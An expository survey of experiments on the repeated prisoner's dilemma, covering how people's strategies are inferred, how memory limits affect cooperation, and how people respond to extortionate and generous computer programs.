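Which of the three is possible depends on the payoffs and patience. WSLS fails in any discounted game with the usual payoffs, including this one, so the grim trigger is the only cooperative resting point. Learners normally keep trying random moves to improve their estimates, and a single random defection ends cooperation between two grim-trigger players. One-round learners with the usual payoffs are therefore likely to end up defecting most of the time, even though some memory-one players that randomise could recover from such a defection.

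## Experiments with human players

In experiments with people, researchers see only the players' moves and have to infer their strategies, whereas in a simulation they write the strategies themselves. In a typical experiment, students play many matches for money, each against a different partner. After every round, the computer ends the match with a fixed probability, so the chance of another round serves as the discount factor δ.

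### How researchers infer strategies

One common method starts with a list of candidate rules. It assumes that each person uses one rule from the list and makes the move the rule requires with probability β. If a person's moves agree with rule k in m_k of n rounds, the likelihood of that person's moves is

Σ_k φ_k · β^(m_k) · (1 − β)^(n − m_k),

where φ_k is the share of people who use rule k. The researcher then finds the shares and the value of β that make everyone's moves most likely. Suppose β is 0.9 and someone's moves agree with the grim trigger in 48 of 50 rounds and with TFT in 46. Those moves are 9² = 81 times as likely from a grim-trigger player as from a TFT player.

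This method can find only the rules on the list. If someone randomises or uses an unlisted rule, the method treats them as an error-prone user of a listed one. Some rules are also hard to tell apart in short matches. If they make no mistakes, TFT and grim-trigger players behave identically until an opponent defects and then returns to cooperation, so their moves can't differ before round three. When δ is 1/2, only a quarter of matches last that long.

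Researchers can avoid the list by counting how often people cooperate after each of the four outcomes, which estimates pCC, pCD, pDC and pDD directly. But an average over many people can look random even when nobody randomises. In a group of TFT and grim-trigger players, for example, the TFT players always cooperate after DC and the grim-trigger players never do, so the average falls in between.

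The four probabilities also may not show that a player remembers more than one round. Suppose someone uses tit-for-two-tats against an opponent who defects at random in 30% of rounds. The player's average cooperation rates are then (1, 0.77, 1, 0). The player seems to choose at random after CD, but actually defects only if the opponent also defected in the round before. To detect this, a researcher has to compare responses to the same last outcome after different earlier rounds.

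A third approach is to ask people for their strategies. Some experimenters offer a menu of complete rules, while others ask for a move after each possible last outcome. Asking reveals responses to outcomes that rarely occur in play, though people may not think carefully about situations they don't expect to face. The format also limits the answers, since people can't express a strategy like tit-for-two-tats on a form that asks only about the last round.

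### Which strategies people use

In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) asked people to design strategies that would then play in their place. Mutual cooperation paid 32 or 48 points, mutual defection paid 25, and one-sided defection gave the defector 50 and the cooperator 12. The probabilities of another round included 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Most of the strategies were ALLD, the grim trigger or TFT, and few people chose WSLS. Asking for strategies had a negligible effect on how people played.

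Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, analysed earlier experiments and proposed a different description, called "semi-grim", in which players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and randomise after the other two outcomes. The title refers to those two outcomes, after which a semi-grim player is equally likely to cooperate whichever player defected, whereas a TFT player defects if the opponent defected and cooperates otherwise.

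Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo had found that people cooperate predictably once δ passes a certain threshold, and Breitmoser connected this threshold to semi-grim play. Setting pCD equal to pDC in the earlier formulas for keeping an opponent indifferent shows that such an equilibrium requires

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

With the usual payoffs, the threshold is 0.6, where the strategy is (1, 1/3, 1/3, 0). The table compares the thresholds for sustaining cooperation under Dal Bó and Fréchette's payoffs.

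| Mutual cooperation pays | Grim trigger | TFT | WSLS | Semi-grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.90 | Impossible | 0.82 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

WSLS can't sustain cooperation at any δ when R = 32, which could explain why people avoided it. But when R = 48, it can sustain cooperation at almost every δ where the grim trigger can, so equilibrium alone doesn't explain why people rarely used it.

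Breitmoser also found that the semi-grim equilibrium is robust to small changes in payoffs, unlike many equilibria that rely on indifference. The earlier example failed because one player's chance of cooperating rose and fell as the other's increased. Two semi-grim players always have the same chance of cooperating as each other, so this problem doesn't arise.

The two descriptions disagree most clearly about what a person does after CD, a round in which they cooperated and the other player defected. ALLD, grim-trigger and TFT players all defect next. If people often cooperate instead, no mix of these three types can explain it, except as mistakes. However, tit-for-two-tats players would also cooperate after many CD rounds, so frequent cooperation after CD doesn't prove that anyone randomises.

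*Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Backhaus and Breitmoser, 2024) reanalysed 12 experiments, allowing for different types of people. It started from memory-one strategies with no restrictions on the four probabilities and found that three types were enough to describe the data. Defectors defect with high probability in every round. "Cautious" and "strong" cooperators both use semi-grim strategies but differ in how often they cooperate in round one. Allowing for different types therefore didn't remove the apparent randomising.

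In *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Romero and Rosokha (2023) asked people to state their strategies and allowed them to randomise, which a majority did. They call these strategies mixed, but in the terms used here they are behavioural, because the players randomise during the match. With experience, people randomised less and moved towards TFT, the grim trigger and ALLD. Part of the disagreement may therefore depend on how much practice people have had.

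In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) asked players to predict their partner's moves and found the predictions mostly accurate, though slightly too pessimistic early in matches with no fixed end. But knowing how people usually behave doesn't tell a player which strategy the current partner is using, so the theorem that extra memory gains nothing against a known memory-one strategy doesn't directly apply to these players.

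### How far back people look

Mistakes give people a reason to look at more than the last round. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play a donation game with a 7/8 chance of another round. In most treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8, and players couldn't see what their partner had intended. The benefit of cooperation ranged from 1.5 to 4 times its cost.

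At this error rate, two people who both try to cooperate see at least one defection in 23% of rounds. They get through eight rounds, the average match length, without an error only 12% of the time. Over a long match, two TFT players would cooperate on half of their moves, while two tit-for-two-tats players would cooperate on about 86%.

People used a wide variety of strategies, and they cooperated substantially more when the payoffs allowed a cooperative equilibrium. In those treatments, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, which means the player didn't retaliate after the first defection. Many were also forgiving, which means the player tried to restore cooperation after punishing. A deterministic rule needs at least two rounds of memory to ignore a first defection and punish a second.

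FORRT's atlas of replications lists one repeat of the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016. The repeat found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. This supports the result Camerer and colleagues tested, though not necessarily every estimate of which strategies people used.

People may also look further back when matches are long, even without forced mistakes. In *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Rosokha and Romero let people build their own rules with few restrictions. The chance of another round was high, so matches were long. Most rules resembled TFT, the grim trigger or ALLD. Some also responded to events before the last round, and these responses helped to explain why cooperation declined during matches. A researcher who fits a standard list of rules to people's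 choices could miss these responses.

*Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that controlled how much history players could use. The 368 students played 150 rounds in groups of eight and were paired anonymously at random in each round. The screen showed the pair's most recent rounds together, from none to four depending on the session. Because partners were anonymous, players couldn't link them to any rounds before those shown. Mutual cooperation paid each player 2, mutual defection paid each 1, and one-sided defection paid the defector 3 and the cooperator 0.

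Cooperation fell to about 10% without any history, but eventually rose above 50% with one round or more. It was highest with two rounds, reaching about 60% in the second half of the session, significantly more than with no history or four rounds. The large gain came from having any history at all, and the evidence that two rounds are better than one is weaker.

People who saw a longer record of full mutual cooperation were less likely to defect. But people who saw two or more rounds of full mutual defection were less likely to start cooperating again than people who saw only one. Between 70% and 80% of people cooperated conditionally, based mainly on how often their partner had cooperated in the rounds they could see.

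### What happens when memory is busy

Players who see a record of earlier rounds on the screen don't have to remember them. Milinski and Wedekind (1998), in *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students play either continuously or with an interruption after each round for a turn of Memory, a card game in which they had to find matching pairs among 32 cards, turning over two at a time.

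Most students who played without interruption used strategies resembling WSLS, which the experimenters called "Pavlovian", and the rest used GTFT. When a card game interrupted play, more students used GTFT. Those who kept using complex Pavlovian strategies did better in the prisoner's dilemma but worse at the card game, which suggests that both tasks drew on the same limited memory.

WSLS and GTFT both need only the last round, but a WSLS player has to remember both players' moves, while a GTFT player needs only the opponent's. People under pressure may therefore simplify how they use the last round as well as how far back they look. The result above is sometimes read instead as a shift from two rounds of memory to one, for example in *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies* (Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues, 2011).

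The large share of Pavlovian players also seems to conflict with Dal Bó and Fréchette's finding that WSLS is rare. The way researchers classify players could explain part of the difference. WSLS and grim-trigger players differ only after mutual defection, so a classification that relies mainly on responses to DC could count grim-trigger players as Pavlovian.

The card game required players both to store information and to keep replacing it. *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (Soutschek and Schubert, 2015) tested these two demands separately. Players played a donation game, with a benefit of 3 cents and a cost of 1 cent, against a computer that copied their last move 80% of the time.

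In the first experiment, 19 people also watched a stream of letters. In the easy version, they pressed a key when they saw a particular letter, and in the harder version, they pressed it when a letter matched the previous one, so they had to update their memory constantly. People responded to the computer's last move in the easy version but not in the harder one, where they cooperated more often after the computer defected. In a second experiment, 15 people kept either one digit or six in mind for seven rounds. They still played much like TFT in both cases, cooperating 74% of the time after the computer cooperated and 54% after it defected.

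This suggests that constant updating interferes with reciprocity more than storage does, although the samples are small. The best strategy against this computer was to cooperate every time, which requires no memory. Each cooperative move cost 1 cent and raised the next round's expected benefit by 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.8 cents. Cooperating more often after a defection would therefore have raised people's earnings, so the result doesn't show that the harder task made people worse at the game.

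Remembering even one round becomes difficult with several partners. Stevens and colleagues showed 216 people the moves of simulated partners and paid them for recalling each partner's last move. People made errors in 9.5% of trials with five partners, 22.5% with ten and 24% with fifteen. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The error rate was below 10% when people met the same partner twice in a row, and it doubled when they met one other partner in between. In simulations with these error rates, the usual cooperative strategies couldn't sustain cooperation.

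### People against extortionate and generous programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg played 60 rounds against computer programs. Mutual cooperation paid 30 cents and mutual defection 10. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 cents and the cooperator nothing. These are the usual payoffs multiplied by ten cents.

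The students didn't know how many rounds there would be or that they were playing a program. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalysed the data, the instructions told them only that they were "matched with an opponent with whom they will interact for many rounds".

Each program used a zero-determinant strategy, which enforces a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. The strong versions used χ = 3 and the mild versions used χ = 1.5. The extortionate programs opened with defection and the generous ones with cooperation.

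| Program | After CC, CD, DC, DD | Program earned per round | People earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 0.692, 0, 0.538, 0 | 19.2 cents | 12.8 cents |
| Mildly extortionate | 0.857, 0, 0.786, 0 | 20.8 cents | About 17 cents |
| Mildly generous | 1, 0.077, 1, 0.154 | 23.5 cents | About 26 cents |
| Strongly generous | 1, 0.182, 1, 0.364 | 23.7 cents | 28.0 cents |

People's earnings against the strong programs are calculated from their total pay minus a €10 attendance fee. Their earnings against the mild programs are calculated from the payoff relation that each program enforces.

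Both extortionate programs outscored the people they played, as theory predicts, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. No program averaged the 30 cents that mutual cooperation pays, so on average the extortionate programs didn't exploit people in the strict sense.

In all four treatments, people would have earned the most by always cooperating. Against the strongly extortionate program, that would have paid 19.1 cents a round, one and a half times what they actually earned. People cooperated with the extortionate programs in only 34.2% of rounds, compared with 67.7% for the generous ones. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With the extortionate programs, it rose from 30% to 40%, which was not statistically significant. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people playing extortionate programs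 never cooperated.

Hilbe and colleagues describe people's refusal to cooperate with an extortionate program as costly punishment. Against the strongly extortionate program, a cooperation rate ten percentage points lower was associated with a loss of 1.1 cents per round for the person and 2.9 cents for the program. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had influenced their decisions.

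But people could have behaved this way without recognising extortion. Across all treatments, they cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program cooperated and 22% after it defected. Over a long match, a reactive player with those two probabilities would cooperate in about 37% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 63% against the generous ones. So ordinary reciprocity would produce most of the difference even if people treated every program alike. It doesn't explain why cooperation with the generous programs rose so much during the match, which suggests that people also learned or became more trusting.

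### Why a later experiment reached the opposite result

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether people needed more time to learn and whether it mattered who they thought they were playing. They recruited 256 students and used the two strong programs from the 2014 experiment, with the usual payoffs in points, later converted to cash.

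Eight groups of 32 students took part. Half played at least 60 rounds and half at least 500, after which the match had a 0.1 probability of ending with each further round. Some students knew they were playing "a fixed computer program", while the instructions for the others mentioned only a fixed opponent. All had pen and paper to record moves and scores, which made it easier to look for patterns over many rounds.

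| Rounds | Students knew it was a program | Program that earned more |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate, 2.94 to 2.26 |
| 500 | No | Generous |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference |
| 60 | No | Generous |

The group that played 60 rounds and was not told about a program reproduced the 2014 result. The extortionate program did better only when students played 500 rounds and knew they faced a program.

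In that setting, students cooperated with the extortionate program in 68% of rounds and with the generous one in 65%, not a significant difference. Cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, this program averaged 3.13, significantly more than the 3 that mutual cooperation yields, so by then it was exploiting the students in the strict sense. Over the whole match, it averaged more than 3 against half of them.

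A generous program earns less than an extortionate one against someone who always cooperates and against someone who always defects, so it has to attract more cooperation to earn more overall. In the 2014 experiment, people cooperated with the generous programs about twice as often as with the extortionate ones, enough for the generous programs to earn more. That advantage disappeared in games of 500 rounds against a known program.

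Neither a long game nor knowing that the opponent was a program was enough on its own to make students cooperate more with the extortionate program. When students didn't know, their cooperation fell over 500 rounds. When they knew, it showed no upward trend over 60 rounds. The program's moves are partly random, so students may have needed many rounds to discover that cooperating raised their payoffs.

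Knowing that the opponent is a program could affect how people play for two reasons. They may care less about fairness toward a machine. They may also see no point in holding out against a program that won't change, whereas a person might give in. Press and Dyson drew the same distinction. Wang and colleagues found that students were more willing to cooperate after a defection when they knew it came from a program, which fits both explanations.

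Experimenters could separate the two reasons by telling players that their opponent is a person who has committed to a fixed strategy. Holding out could not change that strategy, but an unfair result would still benefit a person. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat such an opponent like a computer.

### Extortion between people

People sometimes try extortion themselves. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that these attempts succeeded only in social dilemmas where extortionate strategies form part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempts caused cooperation to break down. In the prisoner's dilemma, extortion paired with full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

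Rewards from outside the game can make extortion worthwhile. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes 49-round matches between people, with a €10 bonus for competitive success in some treatments. Players who behaved like extortioners outscored their partners. The partners often defected in response, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative. They earned less from the game than generous players did in the treatment without a bonus, and came out ahead only when the bonus was included.

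Unequal power has a similar effect. Refusing to cooperate is a weaker threat when the other person can find a replacement. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group could replace another member after every ten rounds. Thirteen of the 29 people with this power behaved as extortioners, and they earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for the other 16. The extortioners cooperated in 37% of rounds and their partners in 59%. Their partners earned 16.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for partners in the other groups.

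Milinski (2026), in *Economic Games*, reports that about 40% of people in competitive experiments were potential extortioners, and suggests this may be the share at which extortion and generosity earn equal payoffs. In the earlier calculations, the factor-3 extortioner had such a point of equal payoffs with unconditional cooperators but not with generous players, and most people in these experiments cooperated conditionally. The 40% could instead result from the bonuses and unequal power in the experiments.
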